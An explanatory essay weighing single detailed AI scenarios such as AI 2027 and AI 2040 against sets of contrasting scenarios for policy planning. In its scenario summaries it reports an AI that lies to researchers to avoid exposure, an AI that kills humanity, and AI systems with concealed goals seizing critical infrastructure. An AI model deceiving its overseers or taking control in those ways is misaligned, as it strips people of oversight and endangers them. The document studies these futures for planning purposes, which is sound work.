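# One detailed AI scenario or many rough ones: which helps decisions more?

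## What is being compared, and who does which?

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with earlier events causing later ones. Armies, oil companies, climate bodies and governments write scenarios to prepare for things nobody can predict with much confidence, and people who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. Some put all their effort into one scenario and work it out year by year, with dates, actors and numbers, while others write several shorter scenarios that differ sharply and ask policymakers to keep all of them in mind. Either approach takes months of skilled work, so a team with a limited budget has to choose one or combine them.

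A forecast is a prediction with a probability or a range attached, such as "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow", whereas a scenario need not be a prediction. A *detailed scenario* is a single future worked out step by step, with dates, actors and quantities. A *scenario set* is several shorter, contrasting scenarios for readers to use together.

In an invented example, a tax office runs a telephone helpline with 500 staff and must decide in 2027 whether to renew the lease on their building for ten years. A forecaster might tell the director there is a 60% chance that AI will answer most of the calls by 2031, but the director would still have to work out what that means for the building.

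In the detailed scenario, the office installs an AI system in March 2028. The system takes the easy calls first, about lost passwords and filing dates, and by 2031 it answers 60% of the 20,000 daily calls. The remaining 8,000 are the hard ones, about disputed debts or a dead parent's affairs, and they last 18 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the old mixture. Daily talking time falls from 200,000 minutes to 144,000, so the office needs 360 people instead of the 200 that a 60% cut would suggest. It also needs extra training rooms, because people who take only distressing calls quit sooner.

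The scenario set gives each future a few lines, too few to cover call lengths or training rooms. In one, the AI system gives wrong advice, a court holds the office liable, and by 2031 all 500 staff are back on the phones. Another is much like the detailed story. In a third, taxpayers' own AI assistants ring the helpline for them, and the number of calls triples. In the last, the government abolishes tax returns for most people and hardly anyone calls. The director sees that the building would be the wrong size in three of the four futures, and asks the landlord for a break clause in the ten-year lease. A lease with a break clause is a *robust plan*, meaning it does acceptably well in most of the futures considered.

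### From war planning to oil

According to SRI's *Scenario planning*, the technique is widely credited to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. It became famous through the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and tried the technique on France around 1970. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that two things were uncertain there: how much natural gas would become available, and whether the government would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. Two possible answers to each gave four scenarios. Shell began to experiment with the method more widely in 1971. In 1973 it recommended the method to the whole group and began phasing out its old planning system, which looked six years ahead and relied on forecasts. Wack complained that forecasts are often right,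 since tomorrow usually resembles today, so managers trust them until a great change comes and they fail. The introduction to his article credits scenarios with preparing Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

Historians have grown more skeptical of that last claim. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study based on the company's scenario archive, treats the story of Shell's foresight as partly a myth spread by Wack's articles and later consultants. According to the study, Shell used scenarios largely to respond to a new idea, promoted by the oil-exporting countries and environmental writers, that oil was a limited resource. The company also showed its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from the exporters. A more sympathetic 2013 article in Harvard Business Review says that Shell-style scenario planning "has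 never really been about predicting the future".

### One future in detail

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a whole book about one future. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that the first machines as capable as people will be "ems" (short for emulations), which are scans of human brains that run on fast computers. An employer can train one em and copy it a million times, and the world economy may then double in size every few weeks. Hanson described more of this future in an interview, MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). All humans soon retire, rich as a group. Ems crowd into a few dense cities, typically think 1,000 times faster than people, and earn wages that barely cover the cost of running them. Most are copies of the best few hundred humans, and most last only a few hours before they end or retire. The era may be over in a year or two, and Hanson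 does not claim to know what comes after it. The book also covers cooling systems, career paths, mating, law and war.

Hanson chose the most likely option where one stood out, and the easiest to analyse where several seemed about equally likely. The result is a baseline from which readers can work out variations, and he puts the chance that it comes true exactly as written at "much less than one in a thousand". Anders Sandberg quotes these passages in a review published alongside *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, and also gives the figures that Hanson thinks matter. Hanson expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that could follow if the book's key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of futures without any assumptions. These percentages refer to the *scenario neighbourhood*, which is all the futures similar enough to a scenario that its analysis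 would still guide action in them. Hanson does not recommend the world he describes. He told Gizmodo that people need to know what is likely "if we do nothing" before they decide what to try to change. He also remarks that writing a single self-consistent scenario seems to be taboo among futurists, who prefer to write several.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group, the Center on Long-Term Risk, broke that taboo in 2021 with *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. In his story, chatbots become popular but most intellectuals think them shallow, and the largest AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. By 2024 the United States and China are fighting over computer chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 AI systems play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026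 AI assistants at last do useful economic work, while censorship and automated propaganda have split the internet into rival territories.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons for the exercise. He said that trying to write a concrete example can teach the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. He also thought that most serious discussion of the future stays abstract, and that most stories are worked out backwards from an ending the author has already chosen, whereas real events unfold forwards. He expected the world to diverge quickly from his account, and he and his later co-authors judge that it got many things wrong but did surprisingly well. He hoped that others would write more such accounts, so that his group could use the collection in strategy discussions.

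Four years later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a much bigger project that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in great detail from mid-2025. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres equal to 2.5 million of the leading AI chips of 2024. In early 2026 its AI systems speed up its research on algorithms by 50%. In 2027 China steals its best model, OpenBrain automates coding and then research, and its AI develops goals that its makers did not intend. Researchers catch the AI lying to them about experiments that might have exposed it, and the news leaks.

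Here the story splits. OpenBrain can press on, with China only months behind, or go back to a weaker model. In the "race" ending it presses on, the government deploys the AI throughout the military, and once there are enough robots the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. It does what its overseers want, and they are a small committee of company leaders and officials. Humanity's fate depends on how well the committee uses its power, and in the story it mostly uses it well.

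Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy" and is not a recommendation. They wrote it one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and they scrapped the result and started again several times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the actors in a scenario and their choices decide what happens. They also see reasons to write such a scenario even if it proves wrong, because a full picture raises questions that the writers had missed and concrete claims let others check years later who was right. They offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

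The same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox note that even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects from how to verify the deal to who should govern space. When they announced *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that it shows what they think *should* happen, as opposed to what will.

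*AI 2040* is a different sort of work from *AI 2027*, despite their similarities. The AI Futures Project says the story is meant to communicate its policy proposals and stress-test them, because it thinks most AI proposals turn out not to work when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. It does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. The story is therefore a recommendation up to the point of adoption and a conditional forecast after that.

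### Several futures side by side

The main British government example of using many scenarios comes from the Government Office for Science, which wrote five AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them with five new ones in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds the new set from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use the best systems, how secure they are, how widely people adopt them, how many jobs they displace, and how far nations cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 and a few paragraphs on each uncertainty, plus a short outlook to 2040.

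| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Cautious adoption, little economic gain, job losses in a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones; broad opportunity and widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, allies share safety standards, the economy booms |
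| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI displaces large numbers of office workers, and the profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and AI systems with concealed goals gain control of critical systems |

The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not predictions, and it gives no likelihoods. It expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that a department can test how its own policy would fare in each future. The office also encourages departments to add detail later by writing more specific stories for their own sectors.

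The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five AI scenarios in 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or many compete, and gives each scenario two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good data and the leading one commits all its resources to a last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors flee but cheap and useful tools spread. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cybercrime follows. In "Big AI", a few firms consolidate their hold on the market. In "Diplomacy", a serious accident slows AI development. "Arms Race" leads either to war between the United States and China or to a long hostile standoff. In "Take-off", AI automates AI research and advances rapidly.

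CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously on its own terms. In describing its method, CFG lists *What 2026 looks like* among its inspirations and distinguishes it from the multi-branch sets as a single vignette that follows one timeline. CFG acknowledges that, to cover more ground, it left out most of the day-to-day disruption and the changes within particular industries.

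Depth and breadth overlap in practice. *AI 2027* has two endings, and CFG tells "Plateau" in steps of a few months, with invented companies and a named month in which the safeguards fail. But the effort in *AI 2027* went mainly into depth, and CFG's went mainly into breadth. Both endings of *AI 2027* share one history up to the branch point, and so one set of assumptions about how fast AI improves and who leads. CFG's five scenarios differ on these assumptions from early on.

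### Three jobs, and one question

Most of these scenarios are meant to do more than one job. One is to predict, which *AI 2027* openly tries to do, and it succeeds if events go roughly as described. Another is to test a plan. A scenario can do this well even if it never happens, as long as it exposes a weakness that the real future would also have exposed. The British set is meant to help departments test their plans this way, and *AI 2040* tests its own proposals. The third job is to get busy people to take a possibility seriously. Wack thought a scenario was useful only if it made managers "reorganize their mental model of reality". *AI 2027* has done very well at this third job. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance.

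Success at one job is little evidence of success at the others. A vivid story may persuade a minister and be wrong, and a dull set of five may improve a policy without anyone outside the department hearing of it. The jobs can also interfere with each other. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027*, "to prevent misunderstandings", that nobody knows exactly when human-level AI will arrive. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates, the dates they thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after, were somewhat later. The title made the story memorable, but it presumably also made the forecast sound firmer than it was.

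The question is whether one detailed scenario or a set of rougher ones improves decisions more for the same amount of effort. Effort has to be held fixed because detail takes work. Wack found that describing all four of the French scenarios as fully as a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work, so the realistic alternative to one full account is four accounts at about a quarter of the depth. Comparing the finished works is not enough to answer the question, because they took different amounts of effort. *AI 2040* took its team most of a year. CFG spent eight months on its set and consulted 20 experts, and more than 70 contributed to the first British set.

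The usual measure of how much a scenario improves decisions is the *value of information*: how much better, on average, a decision turns out if somebody learns something before making it. By that measure, a scenario that changes no choices has no value, however accurate or well written it is. If the tax office's director reads 100 careful pages about the helpline in 2031 and signs the same ten-year lease they would have signed anyway, the pages had no value for that decision. If four rough paragraphs lead the director to add a break clause, their value is the clause's average saving across all the ways the future might go, minus what the landlord charges for it.

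## What does working out one future in detail reveal?

The tax office's director can write "AI answers most of the calls by 2031" in ten seconds. The detailed story of the helpline took longer to write, but it showed that staff numbers could not fall as fast as the number of calls.

The main argument for detailed scenarios is that writing one reveals connections of this kind. The writer has to keep deciding what happens next, and each event must fit the earlier ones and the motives of the people, companies and governments involved. In an abstract discussion, someone can believe for years that AI will soon do most office work and also that payroll taxes will continue to fund pensions. They are more likely to notice the conflict when they have to write both into the same year of a scenario.

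When Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, repeatedly asking himself what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In many places he kept details that seemed implausible to him, because he could think of nothing better. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write out a future that gave world GDP for every year until AI takes off. Shlegeris said he could not write a consistent one himself unless the takeoff was "ridiculously fast".

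That exception is hard to interpret. Slower futures may contain contradictions, or they may just cover more years and involve more interacting events, so that a writer gives up sooner. A failed attempt to work out a future in detail is good evidence against it only when the writer can point to the step that fails.

### Testing a policy by writing it down

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, turned this experience into a test for policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group says that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. It calls failure a "big red flag", while success proves much less. The group compares the scenario to a blueprint. No client hires a construction firm just because it sent one, but asking for one weeds out unrealistic bids. Unlike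 ordinary scenario planning, which explores what might happen, scenario scrutiny checks one plan.

The group lists six kinds of weakness that the test can expose. Some proposals are little more than slogans, such as a call for "democratic" development of human-level AI from somebody who cannot describe what that would look like. Others stop too early. For example, the writer Gwern asked people who want America to reach human-level AI before China what they would do with the year or so before China caught up. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy, assume that somebody will act against their own interests, contradict themselves, or miss the main danger.

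Retraining is the group's example of a bad analogy. The argument is that when machines replaced workers in the past, the workers found new kinds of jobs and societies grew richer, so governments should pay for retraining again. A detailed scenario in which AI can do all office work shows how the analogy could fail. An accountant retrains as an electrician, or takes a job in which customers insist on a human, but there may not be enough of those jobs for everyone. Meanwhile, automated researchers are working on robots, and the companies that rent out AI workers would like to rent out robot electricians too. Unlike earlier machines, AI and robots might go on to take the jobs that displaced workers moved into.

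The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, but the story supports a narrower conclusion, that the value of retraining depends on how soon good robots follow office automation. An electrician's course is mostly wasted if the robots arrive two years later, but it pays for itself if they arrive fifteen years later. This turns a loose disagreement about whether "this time is different" into a question about the length of the gap, which people can at least try to estimate.

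The other example concerns liability laws, which make AI companies pay for the harm their systems do. The group adds such a law to its own scenario, *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using an AI system called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster and is not sure that the system's goals are safe. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives DeepCent the lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly matters to either choice, though it may have prevented some reckless product launches earlier.

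A supporter of liability can answer that this is the wrong scenario to test it in. Somebody who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI expects a future in which courts still work and companies pay damages. The group accepts this, and also that liability might be a useful part of a larger package. It suggests adding such a policy to one's default scenario and seeing whether the ending changes. If it doesn't, the next step is to look for a scenario in which the policy matters, and to ask how likely that scenario is and how much the default had to change to produce it. Supporters can learn from this test which future their case depends on, but judging the law still requires estimating how likely that future is.

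### The technology that did not exist

The group's best evidence for its method comes from a mistake in its own draft. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to pause before either has a "superhuman coder", an AI system better than the best human programmers. Partway through, the writers realised that a robust deal would be much harder unless each country could check that the other was keeping it, for example with devices that monitor what happens inside data centres. Much of that technology did not exist, so they went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme to speed up covid vaccines. They say the discovery also changed what they wanted governments to do in the real world.

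The technology has since become one of the more concrete parts of the group's plan. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it would take one or two years to get ready, and that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander does not say whether the story prompted his grants. If it did, the story had value of information, because it changed how somebody spent money.

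But specialists already knew about the gap. Months before the group described its discovery, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reported that countries could check some AI agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. One scheme for data centres required purpose-built hardware inside them and a shared centre that both sides trusted to run checks without exposing secrets. The researchers thought this was possible within a few years, given serious effort. Anyone could have learned this by asking them, without writing a story. In 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list on the blog Noahpinion, also included faster work on verification. The idea was widely known by then, so this is weak evidence that a list would have turned it up independently.

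The story was still useful in two ways. It showed non-specialists that their plan depended on verification, and it gave them a deadline. In the published version, the two countries reach their deal in 2029, so if the verification technology takes two years, work on it has to start by 2027. A list of worthwhile technologies would not have shown this deadline.

Working with quantities produced a less obvious result, a limit on the whole plan's timetable that depends on a guess about missing chips. According to Alexander, the team estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. It then assumes the worst, that China hides the rest and trains the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that this secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A slowdown that lasts much longer than that is therefore dangerous even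 if everyone else keeps the deal, so the two countries have to get what they want from it sooner. The team had other reasons to hurry, including the tendency of arms treaties to collapse.

Dates and numbers also give critics something to check. Readers asked the AI Futures Project why a secret Chinese project would need until the 2040s to reach superintelligence, when companies racing openly in another scenario reach it in 2031. They could not have asked this if the plan had said only "cheating would be slow". Part of the answer is that the secret project has so few chips.

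Writers can work out a scenario in detail and still be stricter with some actors than others. The group's test is whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves it best, given what the others are doing. Yet Alexander explains that in *AI 2040* America is wise by "narrative fiat", while its rivals act in their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. This is reasonable because the plan is advice to the American government, so the writers have to assume the government takes it.

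But the supposition has to hold for more than a decade after the signing, and Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it hides the hardest part of the bargain. The plan makes a deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman could make the objection so precisely only because the plan spells out its terms, so I would not count it as a failure of the method. But it does show that a long, careful story can leave out an actor's incentives when its writers decide to.

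### What writers say they get from it

Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story for a workshop on "vignettes", short concrete histories of the future. The research group AI Impacts ran two small workshops of this kind, and its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) explains why it collected such stories. The group wanted to check that abstract views about AI have at least one plausible concrete version, especially the views that AI will cause extinction or that some proposal will keep it safe. It also wanted to build better intuitions, notice recurring themes, reduce bias by covering more of the range of plausible futures, and leave a collection for others. One good story can provide the check, but finding recurring themes and covering a wider range require many, so the project sought breadth as well as detail.

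Its method was to draft a story, ask people whether it was realistic, revise it, and repeat until the complaints died down. This removes mistakes that the commenters can see. But if they share the writer's assumptions, the complaints may stop long before the story is realistic.

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a later event at which each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Participants then met in groups of three to compare and revise their scenarios. To guide the discussion, they asked one another questions such as "If your story came true as far as stage three, when would I then expect superintelligence?" This question separates disagreement about whether the early stages will happen from disagreement about what would follow if they did.

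Twenty-three people returned feedback forms, and nearly all said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Eli, an organiser, thought the event was useful mostly because it made people do something they had been meaning to do anyway. Romeo Dean, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, helped run a version for a student group. Participants read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours writing silently and talking in small groups. The organisers of that version dropped the probability questions and thought this was an improvement. They also asked for forecasts on seven AI benchmarks, but later decided that about three would have been enough.

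This is weak evidence that scenarios improve decisions. The participants had chosen to come, and nobody checked whether they later forecast or planned better than people who had spent the day reading. But it suggests that writers get much of what they value early in the process, since these stories took hours and *AI 2040* took most of a year.

### Hanson's baseline

*AI 2027* is written as a history, in which each month follows from the one before. Hanson's *The Age of Em* instead describes how a society would work once it had settled down. Hanson leaves out the transition because a settled state is easier to understand.

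Hanson describes his procedure in *Best Combos Are Robust*. He makes a best guess for each variable separately, such as wages, city size or the speed at which ems think, then adjusts each guess in light of the others until they all seem reasonable together. For example, the speed of ems limits how far apart they can live. A person needs roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em that thinks 1,000 times faster needs a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can go 15 kilometres and back. Hanson therefore puts ems of that speed within 15 kilometres of one another if they are to meet comfortably in virtual reality. This helps explain why they crowd into dense cities, which need so much cooling that pipes fill about half their volume. A reviewer at Econlib called the book "hard social science fiction" because Hanson tries to respect economics as strictly as other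 writers respect physics, but also found many of its claims overconfident.

Hanson defends the procedure by pointing out how common it is. A historian who estimates the Roman copper trade relies on other historians' best guesses about population, mines and wages. Construction managers plan around one schedule, although they know that it will slip. These comparisons show that the method is a sensible way to find a coherent combination, but they are weak evidence of how good the combination will be. Builders have experience from many earlier projects and learn within weeks when a schedule is wrong, and historians can check their estimates against coins and shipwrecks. There is no comparable evidence for checking a forecast of an em city.

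Hanson then varies the scenario he has worked out. In *Rah Simple Scenarios* he argues that the best baseline is often a simple one, even if it is not the likeliest. A major war may well happen in the next century, but he would start from a century without one, because it is then easy to add a war between India and Pakistan and see what changes. A baseline that already contained that war would make every other possibility harder to describe. But a baseline can be too simple. Forecasting is easy if an asteroid kills everyone, but we would learn nothing from it. He compares the approach to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, because the keys are probably somewhere else but the lit area is a good place to start a map.

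Hanson's scenario is easy to vary because most of its details depend on the main assumptions and few depend on one another. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that readers can reject or reverse most of the details and the rest of the book still stands. *AI 2027* is harder to vary. If China never stole OpenBrain's best model, the two-month gap and every choice that depends on it would need to be reconsidered.

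The weak point of Hanson's design is its central scenario. He assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, so employers would want ems for a long time. Other kinds of AI have since advanced much further than brain emulation. Varying the wages or the wars doesn't fix this, because every variation keeps the same assumption.

### Explaining the future to outsiders

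Some people defend detailed scenarios as a way to explain an expert's view to newcomers, without claiming that the details are right or that writing them leads to discoveries. On this view, an expert who thinks many futures are possible holds something like a probability distribution over dozens of uncertain quantities that affect one another, which newcomers cannot absorb. When they ask how things would actually happen, the expert draws one sample from the distribution and writes it up.

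Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, concedes that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, but defends stories that show "how it all could hang together". The story follows one of Sable's many options, chosen arbitrarily, because the writers think all the routes reach the same end.

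Readers of a detailed scenario can make two mistakes. They may reject its general claim because one detail is implausible, which the writers expect. Or they may accept the claim because the scenario is convincing, although one path to an outcome cannot show that other paths lead there too. Showing that requires an argument from outside the scenario.

Critics of detailed AI scenarios also complain that many of the details are impossible to predict, and that many would not change what anybody should do even if they were right. Treating a scenario as one sample of the possible futures answers the first complaint, since nobody expects a single sample to match reality, but not the second, because readers still have to find the details that matter. The AI Futures Project admits this difficulty. A story cannot easily include phrases like "then, with 38% probability", and it does not mark which details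 the argument depends on, so debates can get stuck on trivia. The group added footnotes and supplements to *AI 2027* to address this, but admits that a busy policymaker also needs a short list of the main ideas.

The team cut detail from its latest scenario for the same reason. Alexander reports that the team left its account of how humanity might auction off galaxies out of the main text because it feared Washington officials would find it too strange. The most powerful readers may be the least willing to consider a complete scenario.

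### How much of this needs a long story?

In a footnote to its account of scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project says that more detail is better but that even a one-page scenario is better than none. Its examples suggest that one page can reveal a lot. It exposes the problem with retraining in a single paragraph and the empty slogan in less than a paragraph. To find a bad analogy, someone has to ask "What happens next?" two or three times and answer honestly.

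The liability example is also short, but it relies on a long scenario. The two-month lead, the 50-fold speed-up and the doubts about Agent-4 all come from *AI 2027*, which took months to write. Now that it exists, anybody can use it to work through a policy in an afternoon. This is a reason for somebody to write a long scenario, though it gives the next team less reason to write another about the same future.

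A one-page scenario could probably have revealed the missing verification technology too, if it had included dates and the writer had asked a specialist what the deal required. The limit that hidden chips place on the slowdown is a better candidate for a finding that needs sustained work. The team had to estimate how many chips inspectors would miss, then how fast a secret project could advance with them. Even this result came from a calculation, but writing the story led the team to ask how long the deal could last and to carry the answer through everything that followed.

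A short scenario lets its writer stop just before the difficult part or skip it. This failing shows up in *AI 2040*, which gives its four alternative plans much less space than its main one. When a reader asked why one of them, Plan S, left out technologies for raising human intelligence, one author told readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement that the omission was partly deliberate. He added that he had written the short plans in less detail and "trailed off" without reaching a definite outcome. Asking writers to give every short scenario an ending, and to describe what each main actor does on the way, would remove some of that freedom with little extra work.

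A single page is too short to work out the details of a plan that people already understand in outline. *total research transparency would be nice*, a response to *AI 2040*, calls the central proposal of *AI 2040*, an arms control deal with China, "an old and simple idea". *AI 2040* contributed by trying to work out how to carry it out. A government can learn a lot from a few pages while deciding whether it wants such a deal, but once it has decided to negotiate one, it needs to know how many inspectors to hire, which chips to count and what to do about the ones it cannot find.

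## What do scenario sets offer that one story cannot?

In the retraining story, the value of an electrician's course depended on how soon good robots followed office automation. A real training scheme would also depend on factors such as how many people lose their jobs, whether the government can still afford the courses, and whether employers are hiring beginners. A detailed scenario fixes one outcome for each, so the scheme may succeed there only because the writers chose a future that suits it. A scenario set addresses this by varying what people are least sure about.

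### Choosing the axes

The most common method crosses two uncertainties to get four scenarios, as Wack's team did for France. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), divide it into eight stages. Planners start with a question, such as how many office workers will need new jobs by 2030. They list the forces that could affect the answer and draw diagrams of how these forces affect one another, grouping them into clusters that each lead to one outcome. For each cluster, they write down the two most extreme plausible outcomes. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and importance and keep the top two. Each becomes an axis with its extreme outcomes at the ends. The planners cross the axes, note the main features of the four combinations, and turn each combination into a story.

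An axis has to be both important and uncertain. The number of people who will reach retirement age by 2030 matters a lot to employers, but it is easy to predict, so it should be the same in every story. Nobody knows which chatbot will be the most popular in 2030, but that would hardly affect a training scheme.

Two axes are often too few for AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science used five for its first set, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

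For the 2026 set, the office separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is different from what it does to their jobs. It also added a hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks. The scores below are relative to what the office thinks plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete to build the best AI and most people can afford to use it.

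| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

### One training scheme in five futures

Suppose in 2027 the British government promises a year's paid training to any office worker who loses a job to AI. It plans to pay for this out of income tax and starts building colleges to teach construction, electrical work and care. The Government Office for Science advises officials to ask what each scenario would make easier or harder, find where a plan fails, and look for changes that help in several scenarios.

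In Slow Burn, few people apply. AI mostly replaces junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. Many of these workers have to take lower-paid jobs elsewhere, so the courses are useful to them, but the new colleges are half empty.

More people apply to the scheme in Open Frontier, where technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers. But criminals can also download powerful AI, and their attacks generally outpace the defences. If the scheme takes applications online and pays out automatically, it could lose a lot of money to fraud.

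In the Augmented Growth scenario, unemployment stays stable, but many workers come to depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. They would benefit from training but don't qualify for it because they haven't lost a job.

The scheme is under most strain in the Transformation Economy scenario. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people whom AI replaces find other work. Applications therefore soar just as income tax receipts fall and welfare costs rise. Employers in many sectors have also almost stopped hiring beginners, but the scheme turns away school leavers who have never had a job because applicants must have lost one. Jobs that need physical presence are fairly stable, though, so the colleges are teaching the right things.

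Job losses are even heavier in Take-Off, but the economy grows fast and more of the income goes to people who own capital. A training scheme that relies on taxing wages could run short of money even as the country gets richer. Robots can already do complex work in many industries, so some of the courses may soon be out of date. AI systems with concealed goals also control critical systems, a much bigger problem than any training scheme can address.

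Some changes help in several of these futures. Opening the courses to school leavers and people in work would fix a fault in the scheme under Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and probably Take-Off. Renting classrooms instead of building colleges would avoid waste in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, and would let the government drop a course when robots can do the work. These changes bring the scheme closer to a robust plan. Building the colleges now is a bet, because it helps mainly in Transformation Economy. A government may reasonably make that bet, but it should do so knowingly. It can also choose a warning sign in advance, such as a collapse in vacancies for beginners, and build the colleges if that appears.

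Officials who worked through only the Transformation Economy scenario, however carefully, would probably have found the tax problem and the excluded school leavers, but they would also have concluded that the government should build colleges as fast as it could. The main argument for breadth is that different faults in a plan show up in different futures, and a change that helps in one can be a mistake in another.

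### Millions of combinations

Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI, recommended a more systematic version of this method in 2024. This version starts from "strategic parameters", which are uncertain features of the world that affect which AI policies would work. Examples are how soon AI transforms society, how quickly it improves after that, and how hard it is to make AI do what people intend. Some parameters are fixed facts, while others depend on policy, and a government may be able to change one that a charity has to take as given. In its research agenda, *AI Clarity*, the group planned to combine the parameters into scenarios and then test strategies across them.

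Combining the parameters matters because the best answer on one can depend on another. Convergence Analysis describes a grid with three timelines for human-level AI (in about five years, in about 20 years, or no time soon) and three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Considering timing alone, 20 years seems better than five because people would have longer to prepare. But five years could be better if safety turns out to be easy, because the benefits may then outweigh the risks.

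A grid of nine scenarios is manageable, but the number grows quickly as parameters are added. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI governance, notes that ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. Spending one minute on each would take about 90 working years. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly about only four to six parameters, and that with more they need a computer or a way to discard most of the combinations.

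One way to avoid assessing every combination is to take the parameters one at a time. According to Convergence Analysis, the researchers Hua and Belfield mostly did this when they studied how well European competition law would work in different AI futures, because their five parameters gave 486 combinations. This is quick, but it misses cases where the combination of two parameters matters, like the one in the grid.

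Another approach is to ask experts which values go together. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis objects that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. Clarke and colleagues kept all 26 of their parameters and mapped how they affect one another and the chance of a catastrophe. The map represents a strategy as a change to one of the parameters. This avoids scenarios, but conclusions drawn from the map will be wrong if the map is wrong.

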